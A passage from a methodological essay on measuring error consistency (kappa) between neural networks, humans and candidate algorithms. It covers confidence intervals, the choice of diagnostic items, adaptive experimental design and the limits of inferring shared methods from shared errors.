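| 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 3,200 | 55 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 6,070 | 26 |

Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per system, at an accuracy of about 75% and never above 90%. They chose 75% partly because people lose motivation when a task is too hard. This target is in slight tension with their advice that the reference should be right on half of the items. If people get 75% right, a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to a copying probability of 0.36 for a network that gets 60% right and 0.24 for one that gets 90% right. A candidate algorithm doesn't lose motivation, so researchers comparing it with a network can aim for 50%. Items for such a comparison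 are also easy to produce, so 1,000 is a low minimum.

To test whether two systems are related at all, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of independent systems. Since the true accuracies are uncertain, each simulation first draws two plausible accuracies, based on how many items the real systems got right and wrong. It then generates N independent results for each system and calculates kappa. The p-value is the share of simulations in which kappa is at least as far from 0 as the real kappa. When they compared one human participant with the best network in the 2021 benchmark, a version of CLIP, most conditions gave a significant result.

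Geirhos and colleagues used a similar simulation in 2020 to show how far kappa varies from 0 by chance. For two unrelated systems of equal accuracy, 95% of the values lie between about −0.16 and 0.16 with 160 items, and between −0.05 and 0.05 with 1,280. A kappa of 0.1 on their 160 edge images would therefore be within the range expected by chance. They also warn that the interval Cohen originally published for kappa is wrong, and that influential publications still use it.

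A significant result shows only that the errors are related, which they may be simply because some pictures are too blurred for anyone.

The copying model also helps researchers plan an experiment before they have any data. They choose the two accuracies and the kappa they expect, and work out how often the second system must copy and how accurate it must be on the other items:

c = kappa / f

accuracy on the other items = (p₂ − c × p₁) / (1 − c)

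Suppose a researcher expects accuracies of 80% and 70% and a kappa of 0.5. Then f is 0.84 and c is 0.59, and the second system must be right on 55% of the items it does not copy. To simulate an experiment with 1,000 items, the researcher generates 1,000 results for the first system at 80% accuracy, copies 594 of them to the second and draws the other 406 at 55% accuracy. Repeating this many times shows how much kappa would vary. If the spread is larger than the difference the researcher hopes to find, the experiment needs more items.

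### The published rankings

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 2021 model-vs-human benchmark. For each level of distortion, the benchmark averages a network's kappa over the people (usually four to six) who saw the images at that level. It then averages over the levels, and finally over the 17 image sets. Each level has only 160 to 640 images. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times with resampled trials.

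The main finding of the benchmark survived, since people still agreed with each other more than any network agreed with them. The ranking of the 52 networks was less secure, because every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the ranking from each resample using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average was 0.88. This means that a pair has a 94% chance of keeping its order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues concluded. About 80 of the 1,326 pairs of networks would therefore change order in a typical resample.

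Uncertainty is also larger within single image sets than in the averages. The intervals were wide for images with scrambled phase, for example, and the networks rank quite differently on some of the 17 sets than on others. Klein and colleagues reject dropping the conditions in which a network's accuracy is far from that of people, although kappa can hardly exceed 0 there, because each network would then be scored on different images.

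Brain-Score uses the same human data but doesn't store the networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to estimate the intervals. Brain-Score divides its published scores by the agreement between people, and they undid this division to recover kappa. They then used the copying model to generate artificial results with the same kappa. The networks' accuracies were unknown, so they used the middle of the range that each kappa allows. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals rest on more assumptions than those for model-vs-human, but they lead to the same conclusion.

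Wide intervals matter much less when the difference is large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured how often four models gave the same answer as human participants, with chance at 50%. On trials where participants said they were certain, the models agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, and every 95% interval included 50%. The study estimated that a model as close to the participants as they are to each other would agree at least 92.6% of the time, a gap too large for any reasonable interval to cover. A kappa value read directly is therefore good evidence that people and networks differ, but not that one network is slightly more human than another.

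### Comparing two candidates on the same items

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two kappa values are the same. If two networks are compared with the same people on the same images, an unusually hard set of images tends to move both scores in the same direction, so the difference between the scores tends to vary less than either score alone. The same applies to two candidate algorithms compared with one network.

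Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, developed a test for any number of kappa values that share items or raters. For two values with variances v₁ and v₂, it amounts to calculating

z = (kappa₁ − kappa₂) / √(v₁ + v₂ − 2 × covariance)

and treating the difference as significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2. The variances and the covariance can come from a bootstrap in which the researcher calculates both kappas on every new sample.

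With 1,000 items, accuracies of 75% and kappas near 0.5, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.03. If the researcher treats two kappas from the same items as independent, they must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be significant. If the kappas have a correlation of 0.8, a paired test requires a difference of only 0.04. An unpaired test would need five times as many items to reach the same precision.

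Pairing helps much less when the candidates fail on different items. For the one-digit lookahead and its rival, which never expects a carry after a nine, the correlation between the two kappas is about 0.13, because the lookahead's errors are random. Their kappas differ by 0.026, and a researcher would need about 80,000 random additions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Scoring the candidates' probabilities separated the same two procedures with 1,000 additions.

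Francq, Boachie and Vidmar, in *A paradox when comparing two correlated agreement coefficients*, warn that the bootstrap can also mislead in such comparisons. Agreement coefficients cannot exceed 1, so the distribution of resampled values is cut off at the top. The interval for the difference between two coefficients can then exclude 0 too often, making equal coefficients look different. Vanbelle likewise found that her test was least accurate when agreement was high (a kappa of 0.8) and the sample moderate. A researcher choosing between two very good candidates is in this situation.

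A comparison of wrong answers also needs enough joint errors. If two systems both have accuracy p, the expected share of joint errors is

(1 − p)² + kappa × p(1 − p)

If the network and the candidate are each 90% accurate and their kappa is 0.5, the share of items both get wrong is 0.01 expected by chance plus 0.045 beyond chance, so 1,000 items yield only about 55 joint errors. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 47% to 73%. If the errors fall into three or four kinds, such as missed carries and misread digits, each kind may have fewer than 20 cases. To get more joint errors, a researcher can collect more items or choose ones that the candidate is likely to get wrong.

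### Repeated answers and shared templates

These calculations assume that every item is a separate piece of evidence. Two common ways of enlarging a test break this assumption.

Asking a language model the same question several times does not produce several independent items. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which tests AI agents on laboratory files, called each system five times per file but based its intervals on the number of files. In one session, the full version of its system was right on all 22 files, and the 95% interval for its accuracy was 85.1% to 100%. Counting the 110 calls as independent would have raised the lower limit to 96.6%, far too optimistic for 22 files.

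A system can also be consistent without giving good answers. Three systems in the same session each gave the same answer in all five calls for every file, but their kappa values were 0.09, 0.00 and 1.00.

Repeated answers are still useful, because they show how much of a low kappa is due to randomness in the model. The kappa between two runs of the same model is a ceiling for any candidate. For the one-digit lookahead, this ceiling is 0.47. A candidate close to the ceiling agrees with the model nearly as well as a second run of the model does. Brain-Score divides by the agreement between people for a similar reason. To get an interval for such a comparison, the researcher should resample the items and keep all the answers to each item together.

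The other way is to build many items from a few templates. A researcher might write 50 word problems and fill each with 20 pairs of numbers, which gives 1,000 items. If a model misunderstands the wording of one problem, it may fail on all 20 versions. Vanbelle describes how much precision this costs with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + r × (n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of items per template and r is the agreement, measured as a kappa, between a system's results on items from the same template. With n = 20 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. On the usual interpretation, 1,000 such items give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

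In Vanbelle's simulations, which had groups of two to four items, a test that ignored the grouping found a difference between two equal kappas far more often than the intended rate of about 5% when r was greater than 0.3. The remedy is to resample whole templates, with all their items, instead of single items. With 20 groups the corrected test worked in most cases, and with 100 its error rate was closer to 5%. The number of templates thus matters more than the number of items made from each.

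A single kappa for all the templates also assumes that agreement is about the same on each of them. Vanbelle gives a medical example in which one of two students scored recordings of 20 patients, each swallowing a thin and a thick liquid, and scored them again two weeks later. On one criterion, the student's two sets of scores had a kappa of 0.64 overall, but 0.84 for thin liquids and 0.40 for thick ones. With so few patients, the difference may be due to chance. But if agreement varies with the kind of item, as it may between additions with and without carries, the researcher should calculate a separate kappa for each kind.

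## Which items tell candidate algorithms apart

Candidate algorithms often give the same answers to most ordinary problems, so researchers disagree about which items to use. Natural test sets show how a network behaves on the problems it will normally encounter, while constructed sets concentrate on diagnostic items, where the algorithms predict different outcomes.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, illustrate the weakness of sets of natural images with an imaginary network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. Owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network would do well on ordinary photographs. It could even be more accurate than a network that uses the animals' appearance as people do. Only unusual photographs, such as a phone photograph of a wolf,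 would tell the two networks apart.

### What one diagnostic item is worth

Suppose a researcher compares two candidate algorithms for adding three-digit numbers by looking only at the first digit of the answer. One carries correctly. The other is the faulty rule from the lookahead example, which never carries when the next column adds up to nine and so answers 302 to 147 + 255. Their first digits differ only when the tens add up to nine and the units produce a carry, which happens in 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% of random problems.

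Now suppose the network follows the faulty rule but lapses on 10% of items, and that each lapse turns a right digit into a wrong one or a wrong digit into the right one. Its answer to 147 + 255 then begins with 3 nine times out of ten and with 4 once. A network that carries correctly but lapses at the same rate does the reverse. So a 3 is nine times as probable under the faulty rule as under correct carrying, and a 4 is nine times as probable under correct carrying as under the faulty rule.

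The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable all the results are under one candidate than under the other. Its natural logarithm, measured in nats, is convenient because the contributions of separate items add up. If the network follows the faulty rule, a diagnostic item contributes on average

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats

Every other item contributes nothing, because both candidates give the same probabilities to its possible results and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A random problem is therefore worth only 0.045 × 1.76, or 0.079 nats. A Bayes factor of 100 corresponds to ln 100, or 4.61 nats:

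diagnostic items needed: 4.61 / 1.76 = 2.6, so about 3

random items needed: 4.61 / 0.079 = 58, so about 60

These are averages, and a careful researcher would collect more than three diagnostic items. Three matches give a Bayes factor of 729, but two matches and a lapse give only 9. The chance of a Bayes factor above 100 is therefore 73% with three diagnostic items and 92% with five. The random set is also less predictable, since 60 random additions contain fewer than three diagnostic ones about half the time and none about 6% of the time.

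An item's value also depends on which wrong digits lapses produce. If lapses spread evenly over the eight other possible first digits, a network that carries correctly would begin 147 + 255 with a 3 only 1.25% of the time, and each diagnostic item would be worth 3.8 nats. But language models' wrong sums tend to be off by one, and writing 3 instead of 4 is that kind of mistake, so 1.76 nats is the safer figure.

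The remaining 95.5% of random problems are still useful because they show how often the network lapses and can reveal a network that follows neither rule.

### How the mix of items changes kappa

The kappa between the network and the faulty rule also depends on the share of diagnostic items. On random problems the faulty rule is right on 95.5% of items. The network is right when it follows the rule on an ordinary item or lapses on a diagnostic one:

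network's accuracy = 0.955 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.1 = 0.864

observed agreement = 0.9

chance agreement = 0.955 × 0.864 + 0.045 × 0.136 = 0.831

kappa = (0.9 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831) = 0.41

If half of the items are diagnostic, the rule and the network are each right on half of them. Observed agreement is still 0.9 but chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80. The network has not changed in any way. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures:

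| Share of diagnostic items | Network's accuracy | Kappa with the faulty rule | Average number of items for a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.14 | 262 |
| 4.5% (random problems) | 86% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.59 | 26 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.75 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.00 | 3 |

In the last row the faulty rule is wrong on every item, so kappa is 0 even though the rule and the network have the same result nine times out of ten. The set that separates the candidates fastest therefore has the least informative kappa. A half-diagnostic set is a sensible compromise for reporting kappa, and it follows Klein and colleagues' advice that the reference system should be right half of the time. Kappa with the correct procedure is 0 in every row because that procedure never errs.

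A researcher can still calculate the network's accuracy on random problems from a set in which half the items are diagnostic. To do this, the researcher measures accuracy separately on the two kinds of item and weights each by how often that kind occurs in random problems. Here the network gets 90% of the non-diagnostic items and 10% of the diagnostic ones right, so its overall accuracy is 0.955 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.1, or 86.4%. The same correction works for any constructed set if the researcher knows how common each kind of item is.

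### Items that are easy or impossible for everyone

Two systems may also agree because some items are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the items are easy, so that each of two unrelated systems gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 30% right. Within each half their errors are independent. Over the whole set, however, both systems have an accuracy of 0.6, and

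observed agreement = ½ × (0.9² + 0.1²) + ½ × (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.70

chance agreement = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

kappa = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

This kappa is slightly higher than the average of 0.331 between two people on cue-conflict images. Two systems could therefore have a kappa this high even if they had nothing in common except the items.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, examined how much of the agreement between image classifiers comes from the difficulty of the images. They trained variants of one network, ResNet-18, usually changing one factor at a time, such as the design, the order of the training images or the random starting weights. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which were not used in training, kappa with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the design lowered kappa no more than random variation in the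 hardware's calculations did.

All 13 networks in this comparison were right on 48.2% of the images, and all were wrong on 14.3%. Thirteen independent networks with 69% accuracy would all be right on about 0.8% of equally difficult images and all be wrong on practically none. Eleven much more varied models, including a vision transformer and CLIP, gave a similar result. All of them, or all but one, were right on 46.0% of the images ("trivial" images) and wrong on 11.5% ("impossible" images). Only the remaining 42.5% could do much to tell the models apart.

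Label errors explain only a small part of this pattern. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, the kappa between many pairs of models fell to nearly zero. They concluded that the earlier agreement came from the dataset and had hidden real differences between the models.

Language models show much the same split. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a Chinese tradition of reading a person's fate from their time of birth. All six were right on 44.9% of the questions and none was right on 8.2%. All six were right on 58.8% of the theory questions, but on only 25.3% of those that applied the theory to a particular case.

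### What removing these items can and cannot show

Removing unanimous items lowers kappa partly by construction, because it deletes cases of agreement. With two systems of equal accuracy, only disagreements remain, and kappa becomes −1. With three unrelated systems that each get half of the items right, kappa between any two is −0.33 on the remaining items. With 13 unrelated systems the effect is negligible, but it can be larger if their errors are related. Meding and colleagues point out that the drop was not automatic, since models could still have agreed on the remaining images, but this does not show how much of the drop was due to the selection. A researcher can avoid the problem by using one group of systems to choose the items and another to measure agreement.

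Removing items that every network fails is a more serious problem when the goal is to identify an algorithm, because the networks may all be making the same mistake. If all the networks in a study followed the faulty carrying rule, nearly all of them would fail on problems like 147 + 255, and a researcher who removed these "impossible" problems would delete the best evidence for the rule. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* gives a related warning that choosing questions by the models' results can change the range of difficulty.

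Difficulty therefore needs a measure that does not depend on the networks under comparison, and human judgment can provide one. When Meding and colleagues showed observers pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a network, the observers were right 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, images with several kinds of object, no clear main object or an odd presentation tended to be harder for the networks. The networks averaged 61% accuracy on normally presented images and 34% on very oddly presented ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the images, but these factors explained only part of it. For arithmetic, a researcher can measure difficulty by the length of the numbers and the number of carries.

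With such a measure, the researcher can stratify the items, which means sorting them into groups of similar difficulty and comparing the systems within each group:

stratified kappa = (observed agreement − average chance agreement within groups) / (1 − average chance agreement within groups)

In the example with easy and hard items, average chance agreement within the groups is 0.70, the same as observed agreement. The stratified kappa is therefore 0, as it should be for unrelated systems. Differences in difficulty within a group still raise kappa, so the correction depends on how well the groups separate items by difficulty.

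Matched items are more precise. Each diagnostic item gets a partner that is as similar as possible but on which the rivals agree:

| Problem | Correct answer | Tens add up to | Number of carries | First digit under the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 9 | 2 | 3 (wrong) |
| 147 + 265 | 412 | 10 | 2 | 4 (right) |
| 142 + 255 | 397 | 9 | 0 | 3 (right) |

A network that makes errors on carries should fail about as often on the second problem as on the first. One that makes errors on nines should also fail on the third. A network that follows the faulty rule should fail systematically only on the first.

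The researcher can then count the pairs in which the network fails on only one of the two problems. If the network follows the faulty rule with 10% lapses, it fails only on the diagnostic problem in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and only on the control in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In ten pairs, we would then expect about eight in which it fails only on the diagnostic problem. If the two problems are equally hard, both outcomes are equally common, and the chance that eight one-sided failures are all on the diagnostic problem is 1 in 256.

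Controls also catch habits that have nothing to do with the item. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), whose main analysis of seven language models uses 125 "conflict items", points out that a model choosing one option 93% of the time has a consistency of 0.87 even if it ignores the question. The study therefore measured how far each model's consistency exceeded what its own preferences for certain options would produce. Similarly, the faulty carrying rule predicts a first digit that is too low on every diagnostic item, so a network that tends to write low first digits would match it, but that network would also fail on the control item 147 + 265.

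### Letting the models choose the items

For carrying rules, anyone can work out the diagnostic items by hand. Nobody can do this for two image classifiers with millions of weights, so Golan and colleagues let the models find them. A controversial stimulus is an input to which two models give clearly different responses. In its simplest form, the score of an image that model A should call a 7 and model B a 3 is

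score = the smaller of A's probability for 7 and B's probability for 3

If A gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and B gives 3 a probability of 0.80, the score is the lower of the two, 0.80. If B gives 3 only 0.20, the score drops to 0.20. The full version also requires each model to give the other's digit a low probability, because these models could give high probabilities to several digits in one image or to none. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images with a score of at least 0.75.

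If two models classify an image differently, any clear answer a person gives counts against at least one of them. Nobody has to decide in advance what the image shows. The search for such images can fail, however, if the two models classify the possible images in the same way.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. They showed 30 people 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, each made so that two models would disagree about it, and asked them to rate the probability that each digit was present. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image, predicted these judgments best. Most of the others were discriminative models, which learn only to map images to labels. The images made to separate two ordinary discriminative models were mostly meaningless to people, which is evidence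 against both models because they confidently classified those images as digits.

On the 100 ordinary images, however, the discriminative models predicted people's judgments better than the generative model did. A similar reversal happened with small photographs of animals and vehicles, where a hybrid of the two approaches was best overall but a standard discriminative network was best on the ordinary photographs. Controversial images made up 88% of the digit test, so the overall ranking depended heavily on how many of each kind of image the researchers included. Golan and colleagues concluded that none of the models was equivalent to human recognition, since the true model should predict judgments best on both kinds of image. None of the models predicted people's judgments as well as people predicted each other's.

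Controversial items can also come from existing text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. They measured how often each of nine language models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, gave the chosen sentence the higher probability. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly preferred the same sentence, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers then searched the same kind of text for pairs on which two models disagreed. In one such pair, GPT-2 preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA and all ten people who saw the pair preferred the sentence about rust.

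With these natural but controversial pairs, many differences between models became significant, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa performed best. Pairs of sentences that a program had altered word by word separated the models further, and the weakest scored far below 50%. On a controversial pair, exactly one of the two competing models agrees with each person's choice, so their scores add up to 100%, and a model's score depends on its opponents. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing on ordinary text. All nine models are now old, so their ranking is of little use for judging current ones, but the same search works for any models that give probabilities to sentences.

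The dispute over natural and constructed items is therefore partly avoidable, because a researcher with a large natural collection can select diagnostic items from it. For example, ten thousand random additions contain about 450 on which correct carrying and the faulty rule give different answers.

### Choosing items for several candidates

With more than two candidates, an item may separate some pairs and not others. Researchers met this problem when they tried to identify the rules people use to make decisions. The priority heuristic, a proposed rule for choosing between gambles, first did well on a test set where it matched an established theory's predictions for 89% of the choices. Its performance dropped sharply on sets where the two predictions differed more often.

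One solution is to calculate what every candidate predicts for every possible item and choose the items on which the predictions differ most on average. In simulations with five decision strategies, choosing typical items instead of the most diagnostic ones cut the odds of identifying the right strategy to less than a third. This disadvantage nearly disappeared when the researcher also recorded decision times and confidence. The probabilities a network gives to possible answers might serve as a similar extra measure.

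The table applies this approach to four carrying rules, again with lapses on 10% of items. It shows how often each rule predicts a wrong first digit. The last two columns give the average difference across all six pairs of rules and the expected information, explained below.

| Problem | Carries correctly | Never carries after a nine | Coin flip after a nine | Never carries | Average difference | Expected information |
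|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 352 + 471 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 147 + 255 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 142 + 255 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Problems like 147 + 255 have the largest average difference, but they can't separate a network that never carries out of a column whose digits sum to nine from one that never carries at all. Both begin the answer with 3. The researcher therefore also needs to check that every pair of candidates differs clearly on at least one chosen item. Including 352 + 471 separates these two. Recording the whole answer would also help, because the two rules give 302 and 392 for 147 + 255.

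A set designed around a hypothesis can contain far more diagnostic items than a random one. In the five carry sets that Baeumel and colleagues wrote for language models, the tens digits added up to nine in 40% of the problems, compared with about 10% of random problems.

### Choosing the next item from the results so far

A researcher can also choose each item after seeing the network's earlier answers. The usual criterion is the mutual information between the candidate and the result, which *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) traces to work by Box and Hill in 1967. It measures how much an item is expected to reduce the researcher's uncertainty about which candidate is right. For a right or wrong result it is

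expected information = H(p) − average of H(pᵢ)

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a wrong answer under candidate i, and p is the average of these probabilities. Both averages weight each candidate by how probable it currently is. An item is valuable if the researcher can't predict the result now but could if they knew the right candidate. An item whose result is like a coin flip under every candidate has little value, because knowing the right candidate wouldn't make the result predictable.

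If the four carrying rules start out equally probable, 352 + 471 is the best first problem, with an expected reduction in uncertainty of 0.29 nats. If the network gets it right, it is very unlikely that the network never carries, and a second problem of the same kind would provide only 0.06 nats. A problem like 147 + 255 would provide 0.25, so it should come next. With only two equally probable candidates, correct carrying and the faulty rule, a diagnostic item provides 0.37 nats. This is less than the 1.76 calculated earlier because it measures the reduction in uncertainty, which can't exceed the initial ln 2, or 0.69, nats.

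In practice the lapse rate is also unknown, and some items mainly help to estimate it. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the expected information of an experiment into a part about the type of model and a part about its numerical parameters. An addition such as 231 + 124 involves no carrying, so it gives no information about which carrying rule a network follows, but each answer gives some information about how often the network lapses. A program that maximises the sum of the two parts may therefore choose items that help to estimate the lapse rate, even when a researcher is interested only in the rule and would prefer other items.

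Systems that combine adaptive design with language models appeared in 2026. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes candidates as runnable models, and numerical calculations score them and guide the choice of experiments. Separate numerical scoring is useful because a language model's assessment of a candidate can't replace checking the candidate's predictions.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system called AutoCog for a similar purpose. Its language-model agents start with two theories of how people choose between products that several experts have rated. They design an experiment for which the theories predict different choices, collect people's choices, and then revise or replace the weaker theory.

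In one test, the two theories were take-the-best, which follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently, and tallying, which counts the favourable ratings. The simulated participants used a third strategy, which adds up the ratings after weighting each one by the expert's reliability. Their choices fell between the two theories' predictions, and an agent concluded that the participants were using both the number and the reliability of the ratings. Another agent then proposed the correct strategy.

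In such tests without noise, AutoCog's best theory predicted choices about as well as the true one. AutoCog had more trouble with unexpected strategies, such as choosing against the majority of the experts, and found theories that behaved similarly only when the researchers raised the number of rounds from 5 to 20. It may have had this difficulty because the language models are more likely to propose strategies found in the literature.

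### Objections to constructed items

The most common objection is that a constructed set can change the strategy the researcher wants to observe. A person who meets one trick question after another may slow down and stop using a quick rule that works well in daily life, so the researcher would underestimate how often people use it. This problem is smaller for a network that receives each item separately and doesn't learn between them, but it can return if a prompt contains earlier problems. A network with a bag of heuristics may also use different partial rules on unusual inputs.

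Golan and colleagues see unusual images as a strength, because they show which assumptions a model relies on when it can't use familiar examples. They also say that natural images will always be a necessary test. Both points seem right to me as far as they go. A researcher can check whether constructing items changed the strategy in a particular case. If diagnostic items from a natural collection and constructed ones of the same kind produce the same errors, it probably did not. Mixing the diagnostic items with ordinary ones, in the same format, makes a change in strategy less likely.

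The other objection is that a set of problems built to separate two candidates can miss a third. Suppose a researcher tests only correct carrying against the faulty rule, but the network actually carries at random, half the time, after a nine. Each problem like 147 + 255 then multiplies or divides the Bayes factor by 9 with equal probability. A researcher who adds problems until the evidence reaches 100 to 1 in either direction will stop after nine on average, and will accept one of two wrong candidates on what looks like strong evidence.

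Adaptive selection can make this worse because it keeps choosing items that distinguish the listed candidates. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that such designs become biased when the set of models is wrong, and that the bias is smaller for models that assume more random variation. In the carrying example, assuming a lapse rate of 25% instead of 10% would raise the average number of problems before the false conclusion from 9 to 25. The conclusion would still be false, but the researcher would have more time to notice that something is wrong.

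The remedy is to check whether the winning algorithm fits the network's answers at all. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, criticise comparisons that ignore overall fit and treat every departure from a strategy as random. If the faulty rule wins against correct carrying and the network does follow it, lapses should be equally common on all kinds of problem. The researcher can test this with 20 problems like 142 + 255. Both candidates get these right, so they played no part in the comparison. The faulty rule predicts about 2 errors, whereas a network that is right half the time at random would make about 10.

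## What agreement in errors shows about the algorithm

Researchers disagree about what agreement in errors shows, even when the score is precise and the items are well chosen. Some treat high agreement as evidence that two systems share a method. Others hold that only low agreement is informative. They argue that a shared method would have to produce shared errors, so low agreement can rule out a candidate algorithm, but high agreement may have other causes.

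In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues argue from low agreement in errors to different strategies and from high agreement to similar ones. They call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, and write that "zero error consistency implies that two decision makers are not using the same strategy". But when their sixteen convolutional networks made very similar errors, they concluded that the networks seemed to use fairly similar strategies.

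### When a shared method gives a kappa of zero

The claim about zero assumes that systems with the same strategy will systematically fail on the same items. This is true of a strategy with a built-in fault, but not of one that fails at random. *More Accurate, Less Human* makes the difference easier to see by rewriting kappa as a rescaled covariance. For accuracies p₁ and p₂,

kappa = 2 × (share of items both get right − p₁p₂) / (1 − chance agreement)

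Kappa is 0 whenever two systems' errors are statistically independent, even if the systems use the same method. Suppose two networks both add by the textbook method, and each independently makes errors on a random 10% of problems. On average, both are right on 81% of problems and both are wrong on 1%. This 82% agreement is the amount expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.

More generally, if a procedure has its own probability of success on each item, two independent runs of it have an average kappa of

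kappa = variance of the success probabilities / (average success × (1 − average success))

Kappa between two runs of the same procedure is 0 if every item is equally likely to produce an error, and it rises as the items differ more in that likelihood. It therefore depends on the items as well as on the procedure.

Language models seem to make errors of this random kind. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 problems for each length. Most errors were misalignments or close carry errors. In a misalignment, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. In a close carry error, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

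Bie and colleagues then selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first error on one. The results were close to what flipping the same biased coin at every close carry would produce. Gemma 3 27B matched this pattern best, while several other models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry than the pattern would predict. The experiment tested whether errors at different positions within a problem are independent, but did not compare which problems two models fail on.

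If the coin is a good description, however, two models with the same fault can easily fail on different problems. Suppose each model independently makes an error at 3% of close carries. On problems with 15 close carries, each is right 63% of the time and their kappa is 0. If half of the problems have 4 close carries and half have 20, their accuracies on the two halves are 89% and 54%, and kappa rises to 0.14 only because the problems differ in length.

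Asking each network the same questions twice does not solve the problem, because a network might fail on the same items every time due to small inaccuracies in its calculations, such as the imprecise attention that Raju and Netrapalli blame for many errors. Two networks could follow the same written procedure, each give the same answers both times, and still have a kappa of 0 with each other.

Models with a similar fault can also make different errors because they read their input differently. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also read digits in threes, and their misalignments were usually by three places, whereas those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, were usually by one. All of these models misalign numbers, but they may do so on different problems or give different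 wrong answers.

Low agreement can still rule out a candidate that makes definite predictions of failure. If half of the items are diagnostic, for example, the faulty carrying rule should have a kappa of 0.80 with a network that follows it with 10% lapses. A kappa of 0 on 1,000 such items, with a margin of about 0.06, would exclude this candidate. A lapse rate of 50% could also explain a kappa of 0, but the network would then fail half of the ordinary problems too. The researcher should therefore estimate the lapse rate from the problems that the candidate gets right.

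### Why high agreement can have other causes

High agreement in errors is evidence for a shared method only to the extent that systems with different methods would be less likely to produce it. This evidence is weaker when the systems find the same items difficult or were trained on the same data. For example, CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were both trained on ImageNet, so their close agreement is not surprising and is weak evidence that they share anything more specific. Geirhos and colleagues note that copies of one network trained from different random starting weights often differ substantially in their internal workings, and they leave open why networks still make such similar errors.

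Systems can also agree because of how the researcher presents the test. In an experiment described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of language-model agents had to settle on a common name. Six models did so at the earliest point that the researchers' rule could detect. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, so the models might have shared a preference for a name or for the first item on a list.

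The researchers then gave each agent the names in a different order. The models still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for it, but most needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. One model succeeded in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. The original result was therefore partly due to the order of the list. Changing the order of the options is also a worthwhile check when two language models choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test, because both may favour the first option when unsure.

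### Programs inferred from wrong answers

A researcher can look for more specific evidence by asking which procedure would have produced a particular mistake. Those who studied children's bugs did this by hand, and language models now make it possible to do it for thousands of errors.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, following a simpler rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

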